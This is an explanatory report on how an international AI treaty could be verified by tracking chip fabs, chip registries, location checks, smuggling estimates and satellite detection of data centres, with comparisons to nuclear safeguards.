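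The machines stand in a clean room, a hall where fans and filters remove dust from the air. TSMC planned more than 160,000 square metres of clean room for the first three phases of its Fab 18 in Tainan, about 300 times the floor area of the P-2 plant. From outside, a fab is a huge windowless building with extensive air-handling equipment, and specialist contractors take years to build it. It draws tens to hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so it also needs a large grid connection or its own power station.

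Fabs also rinse wafers repeatedly in ultrapure water. A treatment plant on the site makes it by removing almost every particle and dissolved mineral from the local utility's water. A large fab needs millions of litres a day. Companies such as Kurita and Organo in Japan supply the treatment equipment. An observer would see the treatment plant, the pipes and the waste water.

The gases a fab uses can also help observers find it. Fabs use so much nitrogen that suppliers such as Linde and Air Liquide often build tall air-separation columns next door. Speciality gases, such as silane for depositing silicon and nitrogen trifluoride for cleaning the machines, arrive in cylinders or tankers from a limited number of firms. Some of the fluorinated gases escape and last for centuries in the atmosphere, where scientists can measure them. But these traces could lead an observer to a fab without showing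 that it makes AI chips. Display factories emit some of the same gases, and a fab that makes memory or car chips needs the same kinds of building, water and power.

Memory and packaging are more specific to AI. An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked and wired together vertically. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists only three producers: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In packaging, another plant mounts the memory and the processor side by side on a base that connects them. TSMC dominates this step as well, and the paper identifies no alternative of comparable scale or yield. A secret fab without its own memory and packaging lines would have to buy memory stacks or send out unfinished processors, and either would appear in someone else's records.

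Finally, a leading-edge fab needs foreign engineers. ASML and the other large toolmakers, which are American and Japanese, keep staff at their customers' fabs to install, adjust and repair the machines. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese fabs without a licence, and toolmakers soon withdrew employees. An observer looking for a hidden fab could check for engineers' visas and travel, and for orders of spare parts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes keeping track of the few hundred or few thousand experts in frontier AI, chip design and chip fabrication, without whom a country would find it very difficult to build an advanced chip industry.

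### How small a secret fab could be

Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities worldwide that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. They think tracking critical parts of the supply chain, such as EUV machines, could prevent covert production for years. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert fab for frontier AI chips infeasible today. They expect it to become feasible if dangerous models need less and less compute, because a cheat could then manage with fewer or simpler chips. Even then, they argue, the fab would be larger and easier to find than the data centre that used its chips.

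But a secret fab could be much smaller than a commercial one. About 60 chips the size of an H100 fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. If two-thirds of them work, 10,000 chips take 250 wafers. A commercial fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month gets through that many in less than half a day. A secret production line could take a year over them, using only a small fraction of TSMC's floor space, water and electricity. Research centres such as imec in Belgium already run pilot lines that handle wafers of this size.

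A small output doesn't make the equipment easier to get, because the line would still need at least one of nearly every type of machine and the engineers to keep them all working. But it could run with one EUV machine, where TSMC has many. Inspectors who rely on tracking lithography machines to rule out secret fabs therefore have to account for every one.

### China's lithography machines

Inspectors can account for every machine while one company makes them all, but China is trying to end that monopoly. Its best fabs depend on immersion DUV machines. According to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), these machines print 28-nanometre-class features in one exposure, and fabs can push them to 7 nanometres by exposing a layer several times with different patterns. The extra exposures take time and spoil more chips.

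Until 2026 China also had to import immersion machines, and ASML held 98.7 per cent of the market. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that China had begun producing its own. The ChinaTechNews.com report, citing The Information, said the first machines were due that year at SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, its rival Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

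The news came a month after the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, had forecast that China would reach commercial-scale immersion DUV in the mid-2030s. The forecast may be less wrong than it looks, because China makes only five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Two months later, *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026) described Huawei as coordinating the programme by backing the lithography suppliers and connecting them with SMIC.

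China is much further behind on EUV. According to James, its prototype had not made any chips as of August. An analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* compares China's effort to ASML's two decades ago. ASML's customers did not make chips in volume with EUV until 2019, so China would need about fifteen years to repeat ASML's path. China should be faster, because it knows that the method works and can hire people who have done it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built the prototype in a secret laboratory in Shenzhen.

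Some Chinese companies hope to do without EUV. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips*, describes a company that wants to make chips from two-dimensional semiconductors, which are only a few atoms thick, and to match 5-nanometre chips by 2029. This is a start-up's target, and a pilot line is far from mass production, but success would remove the need for the machine that inspectors would find easiest to trace.

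The chips China makes trail the leaders but are improving. China's most advanced chip in late 2025 was the Kirin 9030 Pro, which SMIC made for Huawei's phones. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026), rated it about level with a three-year-old flagship Android phone. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei expects its Ascend 960DT AI chip in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. That article appeared in the state-run Global Times, which has a strong incentive to play up progress, and a delivery date doesn't show how many chips SMIC can produce.

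Chinese lithography machines matter to an inspectorate well before they match ASML's. Five machines a year could equip several small fabs, and because ASML has no record of them, an inspectorate would need China's own sales records to locate them. To trace the first Chinese immersion machines, it would have to start by identifying the manufacturer, which The Information's sources refused to name.

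If China's progress continues, the supply of advanced chips will become less concentrated, perhaps over years rather than decades. Scher and Thiergart warn that highly capable AI could help find other ways to make chips faster. Still, the number of countries able to build an advanced fab on their own would probably stay far below Kemp's figure of twenty.

### Cheating at a known fab

Even if inspectors knew where every fab was, they would still have to check what each one made. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month prints about 1.2 million H100-sized chips, many of them defective. The yield, which is the share that work, changes as engineers adjust the process. If the operator declared a yield of 65 per cent when the true figure was 67, it would have 24,000 undeclared working chips a month. This gap resembles the material unaccounted for at a plutonium plant, except that the undeclared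 chips would be counted as scrap.

Rejected chips are solid objects, so an agreement could require the operator to keep them for counting and testing before destroying them. Nuclear inspectors lack this remedy. Chip inspectors could also compare the fab's records with those of the memory suppliers. Each H100 uses five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 24,000 hidden chips would need 120,000 stacks that some supplier had made and sold.

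*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sketches a fuller set of safeguards as an illustration, and explicitly does not recommend them. Chip factories would report their advanced chips and chip-making machines. Inspectors would look for undeclared machines, check each factory's design and monitor everything that entered or left. Instruments on the production line would record what it made. The companies that make the machines would also report, and the most important ones might have cameras installed. Baker also considers inspecting the machines directly, but thinks this would be harder, disrupt production more and put more trade secrets at risk.

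An operator could also make AI chips under another name. Scher and Thiergart propose that experts review chip designs and then test randomly selected chips to see whether they match. These checks would matter most if an agreement required security features in the chips, because a fab could leave them out or build in a back door. They rate inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs as highly feasible in under a year, given the political will. They rate tracking raw materials lower, partly because the materials may not be specific enough to AI.

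Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI treaties. Six would track chip production, but only three include inspections of fabs, and only two would cap output or restrict exports of fab equipment. One of those two is the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues. Koopmanschap and Barten also borrow that draft's rule that a fab must stop production if inspectors can't track what it makes.

A complete halt is easier to verify than a quota. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests confirming a shutdown with satellite images and electricity readings, much as Zhang and von Hippel did for diffusion plants. They concluded that the Lanzhou plant was not running because an image from February 2000 showed no vapour above its cooling towers. A fab with cold cooling towers and an idle grid connection is unlikely to be making many chips, but satellite images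 can't distinguish a fab running at 98 per cent of its declared output from one running at 100 per cent.

Even perfect control of every fab would not cover the chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. A cheat who wanted 10,000 would need to hide about one in 2,000. Scher and colleagues argue that new production will not soon make the existing stock irrelevant, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They estimate that if governments destroyed both the existing chips and the supply chain, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft agreement allows existing chips to stay in use, so inspectors would have to find them.

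## Counting chips that emit nothing

Nuclear inspectors can use radiation to look for hidden material, but a chip that is switched off emits nothing. Chip inspectors would have to rely on labels, records, locks and cryptography, all of which people can tamper with. Chip smuggling into China has already tested some of these methods, and they performed poorly.

### What radioactivity gives an inspector

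Many ports and border crossings have radiation portals, pairs of tall panels that lorries drive between. The panels contain plastic that flashes when gamma rays hit it and tubes of helium-3 that register neutrons. Eight kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium, one significant quantity, emits roughly half a million neutrons a second, and very little ordinary cargo emits any. Highly enriched uranium is harder to detect. It emits few neutrons, and a few millimetres of lead absorb nearly all of its main gamma rays, so a careful smuggler might get it through.

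Inspectors can identify and measure the plutonium in a closed container, and they can also work out how long ago it was separated. Reprocessing removes other elements from the plutonium, and one of its isotopes then decays steadily into americium, so older batches contain more americium. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, but the agency's samples pointed to several separations over about three years.

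Nuclear material can leave particles behind after it is gone. In 2003 Iran refused to let inspectors take samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran until it had removed the equipment and renovated the building. The samples still contained particles of highly enriched uranium.

None of this works on an AI chip. An X-ray scanner at a port shows a circuit board and a heat sink, much like those in other computers. If the owner moves 10,000 chips out of a warehouse, wiping the shelves won't reveal that they were there. Empty racks and cooling pipes may show that a building held computers, but not which ones.

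One advantage of chips for an inspector is that each can have a serial number, unlike a gram of uranium powder, and can also hold a secret that proves which chip it is. Most of the substitutes for radiation detection use this.

### Serial numbers, seals and fingerprints

A registry would give each AI chip a unique number at the factory and require owners to report every sale, move, repair and disposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty hardware measures by readiness and puts registries in the near-term group, which need engineering work but no fundamental research.

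An accurate registry would make inspections cheap. Suppose it lists ten million chips and 100,000 of them are missing from their declared locations. By the formula that the IAEA uses for cans of plutonium, inspectors who want a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one gap must check

10,000,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/100,000)) ≈ 230 chips.

If only 1,000 chips were missing, inspectors would have to check about 23,000. This assumes that they choose at random from the whole list, arrive before the owner can bring in substitutes, and can recognise a substitute. The calculation also covers only registered chips.

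Smugglers have already exploited the fact that printed labels can be moved. Senator Tom Cotton's office describes a case in which they built dummy servers, used hair dryers to loosen the labels on the real ones, and stuck those labels on the dummies to fool auditors. An auditor who checked only serial numbers would have missed the swap.

A physically unclonable function would be harder to fool, because it identifies the silicon itself. It is a circuit whose behaviour depends on tiny accidental differences in manufacture. In one common type, each memory cell tends to settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, and the cells together form a pattern that differs from chip to chip. The factory records the pattern, and an inspector can later switch the chip on and compare its pattern with the record. A counterfeiter can't build a matching chip, because even the manufacturer can't control these differences.

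But the pattern drifts with temperature and age, so the test has to tolerate some errors, and researchers have broken several designs by learning to predict their responses. Ansari cites calls for more research on both security and feasibility. The test can show that the chip in a rack is the one on the list, but the inspector needs access to a working chip, so it can't help find one that has disappeared.

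Seals and cameras are the simplest option. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could begin immediately if governments granted access. Seals suit a plutonium store better than a data centre, because a container of plutonium can stay shut for months while technicians constantly open racks to make repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faulty GPU memory in 54 days, or about four a day. Some faults need only a restart, but whenever technicians replace a chip, they break a seal and inspectors must record both the old chip and the new one. Cameras at the doors would cause less disruption, but they could miss a single chip carried out in a rucksack more easily than a lorryload of servers.

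Chips are easiest to count before the first sale, while they are still at a few fabs and packaging plants. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number and fingerprint as it leaves, which would give the registry a reliable starting count. After that, the chip passes to a server maker, perhaps a distributor, and then a data-centre operator, and any of them might divert it.

Counting chips as they leave the factory also misses every chip sold earlier, although in a growing industry those chips quickly become a smaller share of the total. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that new computing capacity was doubling every nine months. If that continued, a registry of new chips would cover about half of the world's capacity after nine months and three-quarters after eighteen. If a treaty stopped production, the share of unregistered chips would no longer shrink this way, and inspectors would have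 to trace them through sales records.

### Finding a chip by the speed of light

Inspectors could also make a chip report where it is. A chip's own claim about its location would be worthless, since the owner could alter it, but no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. The signal has to go there and back, so

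maximum distance in kilometres = 300 × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

Suppose an exporter has licensed a chip for a data centre near Singapore, and a server in Singapore gets a reply from the chip in 10 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 1,500 kilometres away. Even Hainan, China's southern island province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland.

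The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. Even without deliberate delay, a reply takes longer than light would in a vacuum, because signals in optical fibre cover only about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, cables take detours and the chip needs time to compute its answer. Each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the radius. A chip that is where its owner says it is can therefore fail the test if the network is slow or the nearest server is too far away.

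Ansari quotes an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million in total over several years. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly does something similar to track its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

Knowing which country a chip is in may be enough for export controls, but a treaty would need more. Under the MIRI draft, for example, inspectors would have to know whether a chip was in a monitored data centre or in a warehouse across the road. To place it within 100 metres, they would have to time the reply to within two-thirds of a microsecond, which is impractical over the ordinary internet. A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a chip could pass while someone in another country used it remotely. Opening the Senate hearing on 3 December,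 Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

The server also has to verify that the reply came from the right chip. It sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a private key, a secret number stored in the hardware. The server checks the signature using the matching public key in the registry. Because the number it sends is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

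If someone extracts the private key, though, a cheap computer in Singapore can answer location checks for a chip in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem. According to Ansari, the H100 already has keys fused into it at manufacture and could support such checks, but researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's system for protecting secrets inside a processor. If extracting each key takes a laboratory a week, a smuggler can hide very few chips this way, but a flaw in the shared software could expose the keys of a whole generation of chips.

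A chip that doesn't reply at all may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or on a network its owner keeps offline for security. One remedy is to make chips stop working unless they regularly pass the check. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted rules to stop chips from booting up if they lacked a proper export licence.

This would give whoever issues the licences power over computers in other countries. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over allegations that its H20 chips could already be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). The United States can impose location checks on its exports without China's consent, but a treaty covering Chinese-made chips would need that consent.

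### A 1 per cent error

Suppose inspectors have a registry of ten million chips that is 99 per cent accurate. The remaining 1 per cent is 100,000 chips, the number Elon Musk's xAI started with at its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024. If they were H100s running together at 40 per cent of their peak rate, they could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the level the MIRI draft would prohibit, in about seven hours. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 29 days.

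Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem at reprocessing plants. Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA expects plutonium accounting at such a plant to be accurate to about 1 per cent. At Rokkasho, 1 per cent of a year's plutonium would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. If 80 kilograms is the standard error, and they want a 95 per cent chance of catching a loss with only a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the loss must be about 3.3 times that, or 264 kilograms (33 significant quantities). Inspectors can reduce the problem by taking inventory more often and monitoring the plant with cameras and other instruments, but they can't remove it. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its older plant at Tokai was 206 kilograms of plutonium short after 25 years, about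 3 per cent of everything it had handled. Later recalculation cut the figure to 59 kilograms.

Errors in a chip count come from missing records, false records or stolen chips, rather than from the imprecise measurement that causes the accounting gap at a plutonium plant. More checking can reduce these errors almost to zero.

A chip registry would also need a rule for what counts as one chip. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, the generation after the H100's, contains two large pieces of silicon in a single package, and Huang said in 2025 that the company had been wrong to call the package one GPU. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites Nvidia's disclosure that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. Counting each piece of silicon separately would raise the total from 7 million to 10 million.

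Current estimates are much less than 99 per cent accurate. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted the cloud company Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category of other owners. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the mistake had inflated its world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. Epoch relies on revenue figures and public disclosures, so an inspectorate with access to sales records should do better.

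Counting the chips in one country is harder, particularly when some arrived illegally. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk added up shipments, reported smuggling, Chinese production and access to Western cloud services, and estimated that China had about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague then estimated how much computing China's AI industry needed and got 2.8 million. The second estimate, set out in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, involved a good deal of admitted guesswork, so the close match offers only limited reassurance.

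### How many chips smugglers have moved

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made one of the first careful estimates of AI chip smuggling into China. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about a tenth of the training capacity China acquired that year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended the work to the end of 2025 and compared the available estimates.

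| Estimate | Period | Smuggled H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

Epoch's median estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's. The range matters more to an inspector because it spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, nearly half of ChinaTalk's figure for China's total capacity.

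Epoch estimated the total in two ways. First it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases. This gave about 530,000. Then it multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch's central assumption was 25 per cent, based partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected, but it allowed for a range of 10 to 80 per cent.

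Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged diversions, and neither has been proven in court. In the larger case, the US Justice Department had by April 2026 indicted several people at Supermicro, an American server maker. It accused them of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. Epoch estimates that these servers contained about 80,000 chips. However, the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025.

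The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at its sites, it found servers equivalent to only about 86,000. A nuclear inspector would call the other 50,000, or 37 per cent of the imports, material unaccounted for. The gap doesn't show where the chips are. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Megaspeed blocked some attempts to inspect shipments, and that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating.

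Most other prosecutions involve far fewer chips. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. In the United States, a plea deal in the case of the company Hao Global covered 1,776 H100s that prosecutors believe reached China. Another US case involved a Florida company, Janford Realtor, and 400 older A100s. The smallest case on Epoch's list involves a college student and six chips.

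Customs records provide a separate check, similar to how the IAEA matches shipments against receipts. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Chinese importers have little reason to hide the trade at their own border, because selling these chips is legal in China. But trade figures from two countries often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port, and a customs entry for a server doesn't show which chips are inside.

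To make up for the missing signal, American officials have secretly put location trackers in some shipments they thought likely to end up in China, according to *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), a Reuters story. People in the supply chain said the trackers were usually in the packaging of servers from manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro. A tracker in the packaging can expose a smuggling route, but it no longer shows where the chips are once someone discards the packaging.

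### Tracking chips by law

In May 2025 Huang told reporters that there was "no evidence" of smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. He first acknowledged smuggling at the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), and maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to Mollman. Both claims could be true, because a manufacturer can obey the law when it sells a chip and still lose track of it two owners later.

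Nvidia already sells software called Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could also indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The software is optional, and a smuggler would have no reason to install it.

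The Chip Security Act, which Cotton introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for exported chips. Foster is a sponsor of the House version. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could implement tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

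The bill might not lead to location checks by signal delay. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) found that in the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, these checks were only one of several options, and the Commerce Department could choose "periodic on-site audits" instead. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. The hair-dryer case suggests this is a serious weakness. The department's export-control bureau is also short of resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, so it might struggle to carry out many audits.

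The act had not become law by early December 2026. Since July, its supporters had been trying to attach it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described as a new escalation in the rivalry with China. Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, first backed the chip measures on the day of Huang's testimony, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so exporters could keep shipping chips without it until late 2027.

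## The smallest data centre and training run an outsider would notice

Chips missing from a registry still draw power and give off heat while they train a model. An H100 takes about 1.2 kilowatts, counting its share of the server around it, so several thousand of them need a large electricity supply and a way to get rid of the heat. Inspectors could look for the building that houses them from outside, without its owner's help, but whether they would find it depends mostly on its size.

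### What a data centre shows from outside

Epoch AI keeps a public catalogue of large AI data centres and distinguishes them from warehouses and factories by three features. Cooling units, which look like boxes with fans on top, stand on the roof or around the walls. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows beside the building. The third feature is the substation that connects the site to the grid, which in the United States is usually an open slab covered with electrical equipment but in China is often hidden inside a building.

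Cooling equipment is the most useful of these because it indicates how much power the site uses, as Epoch's researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch counts the units and their fans in satellite photographs and uses manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Then

IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

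IT power is the electricity the computers use, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated that they could remove 210 megawatts of heat. The water flow stated in a permit gives an estimate of 212 megawatts.

Few estimates are that close. Epoch expects its figure for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, and misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

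Paper records help to correct such mistakes. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American operators normally need a permit that states the number and power of their generators. Building permits, tax agreements and announcements by grid operators can reveal a site's address or planned size. Purchases also leave records, and *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes combining as many such sources as possible to find undeclared data centres, much as banks look for money laundering.

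Satellite photographs can also show whether a company's statements about a site are true. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tracked construction of a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but a photograph from 3 April shows part of the foundations still missing, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, photographs from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines where, according to the Federation, permits covered 15. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite photograph from October 2025 shows 12.

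Thermal cameras can show whether a finished building is running. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes an image that a satellite owned by the British company SatVu took of a Bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas. Each pixel covers 3.5 metres of ground, compared with 120 metres in the Landsat-5 images of the Portsmouth enrichment plant. According to SatVu, the image shows which chillers and transformers were active. That satellite failed in December 2023, and SatVu launched a replacement in March 2026.

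A compact AI data centre should be a good target for such a camera. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s, drawing 10 megawatts, would fit into about 2,000 square metres. The building would give off 5,000 watts of heat per square metre of floor, about twice the figure for the Portsmouth plant, and would cover about 160 of SatVu's pixels. However, heat is limited evidence of an AI data centre, because a Bitcoin mine like the one in the Rockdale image gives off heat in much the same way.

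Thermal images have contradicted at least one reported opening date. SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures* examined a 50-megawatt building at Vineland, New Jersey, that had supposedly started up in October 2025. In March 2026 all its rooftop cooling was in place, but the thermal review found the building was not operating. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, so it has an interest in the result.

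### What satellites miss

In all these cases, the analysts knew where to look. Finding an unknown site is harder, and the Federation considers ordinary satellite photographs poorly suited to the task. It studied only sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and warns that even these may look too generic to identify without a prior lead. Smaller data centres can occupy existing office or industrial buildings and may have no distinctive features.

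Epoch usually gets its leads from news reports, company announcements, other databases and its own earlier research. Sometimes it searches a wider area, as it did after reading that Amazon had built data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. Its researchers looked for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. A government with a secret data centre would try to avoid leaving such clues.

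By 3 December 2026 Epoch's catalogue covered an estimated 46 per cent (range 30 to 79 per cent) of the world's AI computing capacity. A year earlier, 404 Media had reported 15 per cent. Most of the rest is probably missing because Epoch concentrates on large, recent sites, mainly in the United States, rather than because it is hidden. But Epoch acknowledges that data centres under 100 megawatts are easy to overlook and could together hold a lot of computing capacity. It also has trouble with Amazon's standard design, which can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside.

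Outsiders can also know about a site without knowing who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the site as having 237 megawatts of IT power and the capacity of 199,000 H100s. It names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. Cloud companies often keep their rental agreements secret, and the tenant can't be identified from the roof.

Koopmanschap and Barten report a more encouraging test by Joshua Clymer, who built software to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. Koopmanschap and Barten note that this is a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But finding known data centres doesn't show how many warehouses the software would mistake for data centres in a search of a whole country.

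The results are still physically plausible, because larger data centres need different cooling equipment. At 10 megawatts, a site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of them beside a 2,000-square-metre building looks odd. At 1 megawatt, or about 1,000 H100s, the site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 kilowatts, the whole data centre fits into a 12-metre shipping container, cooled by a type of air-conditioning unit found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

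### From chips to a training run

The amount of training a site can do follows from four numbers:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Scher and Thiergart consider a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which they think a state could probably hide. At 40 per cent utilisation it performs

5,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^18 operations a second.

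In 58 days, or about 5 million seconds, this comes to 10^25 FLOP, the EU AI Act's threshold. The cluster would pass the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than six days. An H100's peak speed doubles with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch believes most frontier training runs now use. At the same utilisation, the cluster would then reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days.

The 5,000 chips draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably too little power to reveal a secret data centre, and they recommend tracking the chips instead. Clymer's test doesn't settle whether they are right, because it didn't cover sites of this size. The largest site his software missed drew 3.2 megawatts, and the smallest size at which it reliably succeeded was 10. Even if the software could find every 6-megawatt site, someone would still have to work out which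 ones held AI chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is similarly cautious. Its proposals cover only computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, which would just about include this example. Even at that scale, it treats satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements to monitoring devices, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work.

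A much smaller cluster can still do a surprising amount if nobody interrupts it. Over a year, the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored could perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP,

about two-thirds of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. They would draw about 19 kilowatts, or as much as 18 American homes. No satellite could pick that out.

The same formula gives the size a hidden site would need to reach each legal or proposed threshold within a year. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals and found that only four set limits on training compute. The MIRI draft has the strictest limit. Another proposal would set its ban at 10^25 FLOP, and the other two at 10^27 FLOP.

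| Training compute | Threshold at this level | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Power | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI draft's ban on further training of existing models | 8 | 10 kW | Nothing; the chips fit in one server |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft's ban on training new models | 80 | 100 kW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act; a ban in one other proposal | 800 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
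| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | 8,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment too large for the building |
| 10^27 FLOP | Bans in two other proposals | 80,000 | 100 MW | A very large data centre with its own substation |

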